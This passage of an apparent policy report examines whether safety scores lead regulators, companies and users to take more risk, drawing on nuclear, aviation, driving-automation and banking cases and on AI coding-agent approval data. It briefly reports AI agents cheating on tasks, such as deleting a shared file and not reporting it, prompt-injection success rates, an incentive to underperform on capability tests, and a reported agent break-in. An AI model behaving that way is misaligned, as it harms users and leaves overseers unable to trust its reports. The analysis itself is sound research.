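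This is risk compensation by design, but the rules keep the offset small. Suppose a plant installs better equipment that cuts its core-damage risk from 8 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000. If the NRC then permits a change that adds 0.4 in 100,000, that offsets 10% of the improvement. Ten such changes would cancel the whole improvement and still leave the plant below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC also tracks the cumulative effect of changes.

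The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed more risk. It chose stricter limits because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. That caution seems justified because core damage, unlike the defaults that German supervisors could count, is too rare for any plant to check its estimate against experience.

The NRC now proposes to rely more heavily on these estimates. Plants can already make minor changes without permission, and under the proposal they could use risk estimates to show that a change is minor. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million a year to the plant's estimated risk, and the total would have to stay below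 1 in 10,000. Under those two limits alone, a plant that starts at 1 in 20,000 could make about a hundred changes that each add close to the maximum.

The advisers supported the proposal but warned that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities. The proposal also requires defence in depth and safety margins. The NRC expected the final rule in December 2026, according to its August presentation *Executive Order 14300* (2026). Under that rule, a plant's own estimate would help determine whether the regulator reviews a change before the plant makes it.

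### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation regulators relied on Boeing for much of the checking of the 737 MAX, as well as for the numbers. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing first designed MCAS as a minor system for rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

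Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis and certification that the agency was supposed to oversee. Congressional investigators found that when FAA engineers raised concerns about the process, their managers overruled them. After decades of mostly successful collaboration, trust in Boeing had replaced independent checks, much as the space shuttle's safe flights had reassured NASA.

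A reviewer applying defence in depth would have had reason to object even if Boeing's estimates had looked good, because a single broken sensor could trigger the system. But the reviewer would also have needed the independence to insist. Boeing's choices had more to do with competition from a new Airbus model than with a reassuring score, since modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft.

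### Who supplies the numbers under AI law

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a few jurisdictions are starting to make parts of it law. The European Union, California and New York all rely heavily on the companies they regulate.

| Law | Who produces the numbers | Who sets acceptable risk | Does a good result reduce duties or liability? |
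|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Mostly the company, sometimes with outside evaluators | The company, subject to review by the European Commission | It can reduce some testing duties under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | The company | No |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company counts the operations and notifies the European Commission. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold depends only on the amount of computing, so it is no higher for a safer model. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

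The July 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. A signatory writes its own safety framework, defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and promises to go ahead only if its model stays within that level. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, so the company's judgement isn't necessarily final.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, who must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Good test results don't exempt a company from these duties under either law. Neither law gives companies immunity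 from lawsuits, though a company could try to use good results as evidence that it had been careful.

Both state laws define a catastrophe by its size, as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). But neither law limits how likely such an event may be. The NRC can tell a plant's operator that a total risk of 1 in 5,000 a year is too high to allow most further increases. A California official has no comparable figure for an AI model and has to ask whether the company followed its own framework.

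Because companies can be fined for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to promise less and to use vague terms that are hard to break. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see when a company loosens a standard.

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that every company would measure the same way. For misuse, they would multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm it would do. They would then adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model, using a factor of 1 for public access through the company's servers and potentially more for a model that anyone can download. Unlike a refusal rate, this figure would rise with exposure. But their numbers for cyberattacks are illustrative, and they found too little evidence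 to propose any figure for biological weapons.

### How a weak standard can make a product less safe

A standard can also backfire if it applies to only one of the companies that make a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, which increases the revenue they share.

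In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The two split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will add the full 0.49 itself. The specialist's share of the revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.240, so it still makes a small profit.

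| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety here is small, but when the companies split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the product could end up as much as a quarter less safe. A standard of 0.5 or above can't backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split, unless one company takes everything, some weak standard on the specialist will backfire.

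Regulating both companies can double safety and still increase each company's profits. Neither can trust the other to keep a promise to spend more on safety unless a rule requires both to do so.

In the model, the regulator can measure safety perfectly, and companies always obey or leave the market. Customers pay more for safety, and one company's safety work can replace the other's. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI. A specialist may be unable to fix a dangerous ability in an AI model it didn't train, and a developer with its own customers would have other reasons to keep its model safe.

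This result is also crowding out rather than risk compensation, because nobody uses the product more. Current AI laws don't closely match the harmful case. The EU regulates both developers of general-purpose AI and companies that build certain high-risk products, while SB 53 applies to the developers. The model is a better warning about future laws that regulate only the final product.

### Has an AI regulator relaxed a rule because of a score?

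No AI regulator is known to have relaxed a rule because a model got a good safety score. The laws are new, and most of them give regulators no score to act on.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to relaxing a requirement on the basis of scores. A company normally has to bring in independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, but it can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of relevant abilities, apart from minor differences, and the company must know of no other change that would make the new model riskier.

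The exemption makes sense if it saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models. But it gives a company a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so the company has less reason to make the model show everything it can do. German banks had a similar incentive, but they could save billions of euros in capital, while an AI company saves the cost and delay of an outside evaluation. The Commission could check for the same bias by having outsiders test a random sample of the exempt models and comparing their results with the companies' own.

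## How users respond to safety ratings and accuracy figures

Most AI users have no rule for acting on a safety score, so they decide for themselves how far to rely on the system. In several experiments, telling people that an AI system was accurate made them follow it more. There is much less evidence on whether published safety ratings change what people do. The best data on people giving AI agents more freedom come from programmers, who seem to respond mostly to their own experience and to the nuisance of approving every step.

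### Experiments with stated accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Only reliance changes people's exposure to risk, and people who report trusting a system may not rely on it. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that estimated their earnings. The drivers' plans to rely on the tool depended on how accurate its estimates had seemed, while their trust scores had no significant effect. A survey in which people say they trust certified AI more is therefore weak evidence that they would take more risks with it.

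In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach told participants how accurate a model was, then counted how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants saw for themselves affected their choices, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they saw.

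Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with a machine's help. They varied the machine's stated accuracy from 87% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. People followed the machine less as the figure fell, but the decline was fairly small. Even when told it was 50% accurate, they followed it more than when given no figure. When Lai and Tan also explained the 50% as a frequency, people followed the machine about 10% less, which suggests that many had not understood the percentage.

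This effect is not reliable. In a later experiment on the same kind of task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase how often people followed the machine, though people did follow it more when it was right than when it was wrong. The study was about training people to spot fake reviews, and people who have some idea of what to look for may need an accuracy figure less.

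Research on language models has mostly varied signals other than safety ratings and accuracy figures. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews studies in which accuracy information increased reliance on older AI systems. It also reviews studies of language models in which explanations increased reliance and expressions of uncertainty reduced it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which source citations could raise trust even when the sources gave weak support. A safety label might reassure people in the same way, whether or not they know what the testers did.

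More reliance can be good or bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, found that the way advice was presented changed how often people followed it but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. In a yes-or-no task, someone who couldn't tell this AI's good advice from its bad advice and followed 70% of it would be right 60% of the time. A favourable label that persuaded them to follow 90% would raise their accuracy to 70%.

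The result reverses if the label is wrong and the AI is right only 40% of the time. Raising reliance from 70% to 90% then cuts the person's accuracy from 46% to 42%. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore uses a benchmark based on payoffs, in which a rational person follows either the human or the AI, depending on which has the higher expected payoff. An AI that is usually right can still be the worse choice if its rare errors are harmful enough.

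Few of these experiments tested anything close to a published safety rating. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments that used signals such as uncertain wording in an answer, or a description of the situations in which an AI tends to fail. Those signals relate to the answer or task at hand, whereas a rating describes the whole system. The participants were also deciding whether to accept advice, while someone who gives an agent access to their files is deciding what it may do unsupervised.

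### Partial automation in cars

Partial driving automation gives a better idea of how people behave when a machine takes over more of a risky task. These systems keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control. If drivers pay less attention because the system seems to be working well, they could lose some or all of any safety gain.

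The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have looked for that gain in crash records and insurance claims. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". HLDI's figures, which AutoInformed and Publicnow summarise, cover partial automation separately from simpler systems that warn of a collision or brake in an emergency.

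| Cars | Technology | Claims for damage to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | Collision warning and automatic braking | 8% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | Partial automation as well | No additional benefit |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | Collision warning and automatic braking | 13% lower |
| BMW, 2013–17 | Partial automation | No statistically significant reduction |

Inattention would explain these results, and there is some evidence for it. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that regular users of partial automation said they were more likely to eat or text while using it than while driving unassisted. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

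But the claims data do not establish that reduced driver attention fully offsets the safety benefit of partial automation. To establish that, researchers would need to know how many crashes the system would prevent if drivers stayed as attentive as before. It might prevent very few, because it mainly helps with rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which warnings and automatic braking already reduce. According to Claims Journal, automatic braking halves rear-end collisions. In a 2023 field study of Cadillac drivers, LeBlanc and colleagues also found a sign of safer driving, as hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions.

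The differences between brands suggest that design affects how people use the systems. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* notes that Nissan's system stays on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. Nissan's drivers, who can share the steering with the car, were the least likely to treat it as self-driving. Hands-free driving doesn't explain the whole difference, because Tesla's system required hands on the wheel, as Nissan's did. But the comparison covers only three brands with different customers, so it doesn't prove that design caused the difference.

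IIHS also rates these systems, but mostly on how well they keep drivers involved. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the lead researcher said that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road, and that many systems could be used with passengers unbelted. Claims Journal reported that eleven systems, including two from Tesla, were rated "poor". A good rating for driver involvement is less likely to mislead than a good score for steering, because it is evidence that the car will warn a driver who stops paying attention.

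### Coding agents that run without approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for the user's approval before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

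Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is a reasonable reading, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works less well than refusing permission if the agent has already deleted something. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, not just the same users over time. Everyone in the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been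 more willing to skip approvals from the start.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's models nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Jumps would have been more likely if users had been reacting to the test results that come with a release. However, this measure covers only the longest one in a thousand turns, and users might respond to a score slowly.

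Some of the apparent trust is probably fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

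Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice when it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it considers dangerous and allows the rest, stopped 89% of the same commands.

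Partly because of these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The developer responded to a score on its users' behalf, so even users who never read the results got an agent that interrupts them less often.

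The safety gain from auto mode seems much larger than the increase in use so far. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so under auto mode the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number got through. Teams and companies that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes. If attempts at dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the increase would cancel about 4% of the safety gain.

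That estimate depends on the testers behaving like real users. They may have been less careful, because a bad command in the test environment would not have damaged their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, there was a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using that smaller difference, the offset would be about 15%. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the number of code changes does not measure boldness. Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, when nobody is likely to interrupt them.

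Switching to auto mode can only have made things safer for people who had already switched off every check, since it gives them some protection and is nearly as convenient. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping checks altogether.

### Why experience differs from a published score

A programmer who has watched an agent for months knows how it behaves on their own projects. A safety score instead measures how the system behaves on other people's tasks, often while attackers try to make it fail, and a user can act on the score before trying the system. The score can also reach every user at once, so an error in it can lead thousands of people to make the same mistake.

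People learn from experience if they can see the results. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants found out after each question whether a language model's advice had been right, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on it. The paper notes that such immediate feedback may be unusual, and least likely where overreliance would be most worrying. Without it, users may have to notice that the model has contradicted itself or something they know well.

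Users' own experience is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes a disaster in one of every 1,000 sessions on average. After 750 sessions, 47% of users will not have seen any, and may reasonably feel that the agent is safe. But 10,000 people who each run 750 sessions will see about 7,500 disasters in total. A good public score could pool that information and correct users who have merely been lucky, though a bad one would make them more confident.

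### What public ratings tell a buyer

Gray Swan launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026 with a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

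A company might sensibly use these figures to choose an agent, and then use the agent so much more that it suffers more failures. Suppose its old agent fails in 5% of runs and it supervises 100 runs a month, for about 5 failures. It switches to an agent that fails in 1% of runs, stops supervising and runs it 1,000 times a month, for about 10 failures. With use unchanged, the switch would have prevented about 4 failures a month, but the 900 extra runs add about 9, so the offset is 225%.

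Without the supervisors, more failures go uncaught. If they used to catch half, 2.5 failures a month got past them, and that number has quadrupled to ten. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 4.3 a month got past them, and the number has slightly more than doubled. The company also gets 990 successful runs instead of 95. That could easily be worth a few more failures if each one takes an hour to clean up, but not if one of the ten deletes the customer database.

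The figures are also less precise than they look. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A company running it 1,000 times on similar tasks could therefore see anywhere from 12 to 78 cases of cheating, and this range may not apply if its tasks differ from those tested. The UK AI Security Institute also calls its own cheating rates lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

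A different test can reverse the ranking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's results for prompt injection. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from about 2.5% or less for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, the best performers, to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should care more about these figures than about cheating.

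The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, so it can't help a buyer choose between one company's models.

| Company | Institute's grade, July 2026 | Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
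| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Google DeepMind's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight, although a single grade covers both.

The grades are unlikely to make many readers complacent, since no company got an A in any category. But a company that ranks first can still advertise its rank without mentioning its C+. The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had scored highest for risk assessment, with 2.54 out of 4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. But the institute had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely within the company. That advice would have prepared readers for the July break-in better than the score did.

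### Who acts on scores

In experiments, people respond to accuracy figures at least some of the time. It is much less clear whether they respond to safety rankings. Experience, fatigue and default settings explain the data on coding agents better than published scores do. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. Nobody has shown how much of that growth, if any, came from better safety results.

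Corporate buyers have more reason to study the scores, and more power to act on them. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for smaller customers, it kept it optional for large businesses so their administrators could review the change. Garner Health, a healthcare company, had already made it the default for all 550 employees. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's tracker will help businesses judge a model's risks and start a "race to the top" among developers. The published accounts of companies adopting auto mode come from Anthropic, which chose satisfied customers, and they focus more on speed and fatigue than on test results. It is too early to know whether Gray Swan's tracker has changed what any company buys or how freely it lets agents act.

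Insurers have the strongest financial reason to care whether a good score leads to fewer losses. For cars, their researchers compared claims for vehicles with and without each technology, which captures changes in how people drive as well as how well the technology works. They found that automatic braking reduced claims, while partial automation apparently did not. AI agents have no comparable public record of claims, so an insurer pricing their risk today has to rely much more on test scores and on what customers say about how they use the agents.

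## Measuring the offset and designing scores that limit it

An AI company could check how it responds to safety scores much as insurers check how drivers respond to safety devices, since it already has test results, usage logs and incident reports. It is less likely to have a record of how widely it planned, before seeing the score, to release the system.

### How to test for compensation inside a company

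The test has to start before the safety results arrive, with managers writing down how many users they plan to admit, what the system may do, how long it may run unattended and how often a person must approve its actions. Ideally, they write a plan for each of several possible results. If they would admit 10,000 users at an attack success rate of 10% and 50,000 at 1%, the extra 40,000 users are their planned response to the better score. An outsider keeps the plan so that nobody can rewrite it.

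After the release, the assessor records actual exposure in the same terms and estimates the harm rate from a random sample of real sessions. Reusing the test score as the harm rate would hide any error in the score.

Managers who know that someone will check their plan may write an ambitious one, so that any later expansion looks as if they had always intended it. To avoid this problem, the company could run an experiment in which it gives its reviewers identical descriptions of a product with randomly assigned safety scores, then asks how much access they would allow. This would isolate the effect of the score, although reviewers might decide differently when revenue is at stake.

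Assessors could also look for cases where the score changed but the system didn't, as when JPMorgan's new model halved its measured risk overnight. In AI this happens when a harder test gives an existing product a worse result. If a company widens access after a better score but doesn't narrow it after a worse one, its scores can only increase exposure.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1 million unsupervised actions a month. One action in 1,000 exposes it to a prompt injection, and 10% of these attacks succeed, causing 100 incidents a month. Better defences then cut the success rate tenfold, to 1%, while unsupervised actions grow twentyfold, to 20 million. The agent now faces 20,000 attacks a month, of which 200 succeed, so incidents have doubled.

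Counting only users would miss most of this growth. If there were four times as many users, each running 2.5 times as many actions, and twice the share of actions went unchecked, incidents would rise from 10 to 200 a month. Someone who counted only users would expect 40.

How much of the doubling is risk compensation depends on what the company would have done at the old success rate.

| Monthly actions planned at the old rate | Incidents under that plan, old defences | Same plan, new defences | Actual incidents | Offset |
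|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 200 | 211% |
| 2 million | 200 | 20 | 200 | 100% |
| 8 million | 800 | 80 | 200 | 17% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 0% |

A company that had planned to stay at 1 million actions lost more than twice the expected gain. One that would have reached 8 million anyway lost only a sixth of that gain, and its new defences mean it has 600 fewer incidents a month than it would have had under its original plan. The usage logs and incident reports are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which case applies without knowing what the company had planned.

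The example also holds the frequency of attacks constant. But a popular agent is a more attractive target. If one action in 500 were attacked, there would be 400 incidents. Each incident might also do more damage if the company had since let the agent make payments.

### What companies publish and what else could explain the growth

Companies publish much more about how their systems perform in tests than about how people use them.

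| Input | What is usually public |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate in tests | Often, but not always with the number of attempts |
| Users | Occasionally, as with Anthropic's 1,000-person browser pilot |
| Permissions and default settings | Usually, in product announcements |
| Run length and supervision | Occasionally, as in Anthropic's studies of its coding agent |
| Frequency of real attacks | Rarely |
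| Real incidents | Some individual cases, but rarely a rate |
| Exposure planned before the score | No known example |

Safety documents can leave exposure vague. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the argument covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The term could have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

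Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether better defences cause people to take more risk. Rising capability is the most serious confounder, because new models often have better defences and are also more useful, so people would use them more even if their defences were no better. Competition is another, since a rival's launch can lead a company to release a model sooner, whatever the tests found. Causation can also run in reverse, when a company improves its defences because it has already decided to expand. The best comparisons would therefore come from updates that change only the safeguards, not the model, price or features.

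### Checking a score against what happened

Banks have long had to compare their risk figures with their losses. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts how often its daily loss exceeded its 99% Value at Risk (VaR) over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone with no penalty, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The multiplier that turns VaR into required capital rises from 3 in the green zone to 3.4 at five exceptions and 4 in the red zone.

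The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off could reliably separate good models from bad ones. Its probabilities show how often a model lands in the wrong zone by chance.

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

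A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of passing. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, so a doubtful result counts against the bank, which gains from a low figure.

Backtesting did not warn supervisors before the 2008 crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen found that four of five large American banks had an exception rate statistically indistinguishable from the correct 1% over the whole sample. But almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, after years in which the banks would have been rated green. At two of the banks, VaR rose only slowly while large losses continued. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article on Risk.net, concludes that exceptions cannot be used to predict which banks will fail.

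The penalties may also have been too small to make banks choose the most reliable models, as *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) concluded.

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, close some gaps. Banks must leave fees out of the trading results they compare with VaR, because steady fee income can hide losses. A day with a missing figure counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by failing to measure. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of its own model. But the multiplier for the bank as a whole can still rise by only a third at most.

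An AI regulator could borrow the method by having outsiders try 250 new attacks on a system whose developer reports a 1% success rate. The probabilities in the table would then apply, provided the attacks were independent and resembled the developer's. For a reported rate of 0.1%, 250 attacks would be far less informative. The outsiders would see no successes 78% of the time if the reported rate were accurate, and 61% of the time if the true rate were twice as high. Lower rates take more attacks to check, and the outsiders would need about 2,500 to learn as much as they would from 250 at a reported rate of 1%.

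### Counting how bad the worst cases are

Regulators also changed the measure because VaR had failed to capture extreme losses, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to the market-risk rules. The Basel rules now base modelled capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR cut-off.

The bank's 99% VaR was $10 million whatever happened on its five worst days, but its expected shortfall depends on how much it lost on those days. It is $14.2 million if the losses were $11, $12, $14, $16 and $18 million, and $190 million if they were $50, $100, $150, $250 and $400 million. The desk that sold two disaster-insurance contracts has an expected shortfall of $100 million, even though its VaR is zero.

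But an average of rare losses is hard to estimate. If the $400 million day had been an ordinary one, the bank's expected shortfall would have been $112 million instead of $190 million. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall, based on banks' trading results, were reasonably close to the average extreme loss before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it. Supervisors still backtest with VaR. They can count the exceptions in a year, but there are too few to check their average size.

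For AI agents, the equivalent would be to report how much damage successful attacks do as well as how often they succeed. An attack that reads a calendar and one that empties a bank account count equally toward the success rate. Someone would have to judge how harmful each outcome is, and the worst ones might never occur in testing.

### Caps that ignore the score

A leverage cap limits how much a bank can own for each dollar of capital, regardless of how risky the bank estimates its assets to be. After the crisis, the Basel Committee set minimum capital at 3% of a bank's total exposure, which includes some items kept off its balance sheet. Banks must also satisfy the risk-based rules.

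Under the VaR rule alone, the bank with capital of 4 could double its assets from 100 to 200 when its VaR per dollar halved. A 3% leverage cap limits its assets to 133, which cuts the offset from 100% to 33%. If the lower VaR is wrong and the bank loses 4% of its assets, it loses 5.3 instead of 8. Even with the cap, the loss exceeds the bank's capital.

The cap requires the same capital for a safe bond as for a risky one, so a bank at its limit can earn more by buying the risky one. Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan found that banks affected by the American version of the cap shifted towards riskier securities, but overall bank risk did not rise, apparently because the banks also had more capital. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Bank of England reached a similar conclusion about European banks. These results support using the cap as a second limit, since on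 its own it would not distinguish between safe and risky assets.

In the worked example, a cap of 5 million unsupervised actions a month would hold incidents to 50 instead of 200. The company would lose 15 million useful actions a month, a large sacrifice if most incidents are trivial. It would also have an incentive to allow riskier actions, as banks chose riskier assets, so the cap would need to cover permissions too. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* classifies access control as a safeguard, so wider access can weaken a system's protection as well as increase its use.

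The cap could still rise, but only on evidence from real use. If the developer's estimates are right, 5 million actions should produce about 50 incidents a month, and 100 would be a clear sign that something was wrong. A company that waited for those results before expanding would discover that a score was misleading while the system was doing a quarter of the damage it would do after the expansion. This works much less well for catastrophes, because a system can go years without one and still be too dangerous.

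*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) proposes stricter limits of this kind, such as barring AI companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or restricting the computing power they spend on it. None of these limits would change because a model scored well. By contrast, OpenAI has proposed limits on capability that would change as confidence in safety improves, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Shared limits would reduce the pressure from competitors, but if confidence rests on scores that overstate safety, the limits would rise when they should stay in place.

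### Who measures, and who can loosen the limit

Setting a limit in advance prevents a company from choosing a standard to fit its results. The company also must not be able to relax the limit on its own, as Lehman did. An outside body could approve any loosening, while the company could still tighten its rules at once. The main drawback is that bad rules would last longer. Anthropic had sensible reasons for some of its revisions, and an outside body might have taken months to accept them or rejected them out of caution.

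Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a check on management, but the company's own board still makes the final decision. Outside approval also needs enforcement. JPMorgan, for example, used its new VaR model without getting the required approval.

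German banks gave lower risk estimates when doing so reduced their capital requirements, so the case for independent measurement is strong in banking. An assessor with nothing to gain from an AI model's release has no such reason to underestimate its risk, though one who depends on the developer for future work might. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and warns against choosing teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

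Independent reviews take time and give reviewers less access to the company. The review of Google DeepMind's argument took six people about one day a week for three months, and they had little contact with the company. A product may have new features by the time such a review finishes. GovAI lists a September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues that argues for "embedded assessments", which allow deeper study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Assessors with this access could also collect the exposure plans and usage logs needed to test for compensation, though working closely with staff for months could make them less independent.

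### Ranges instead of single figures

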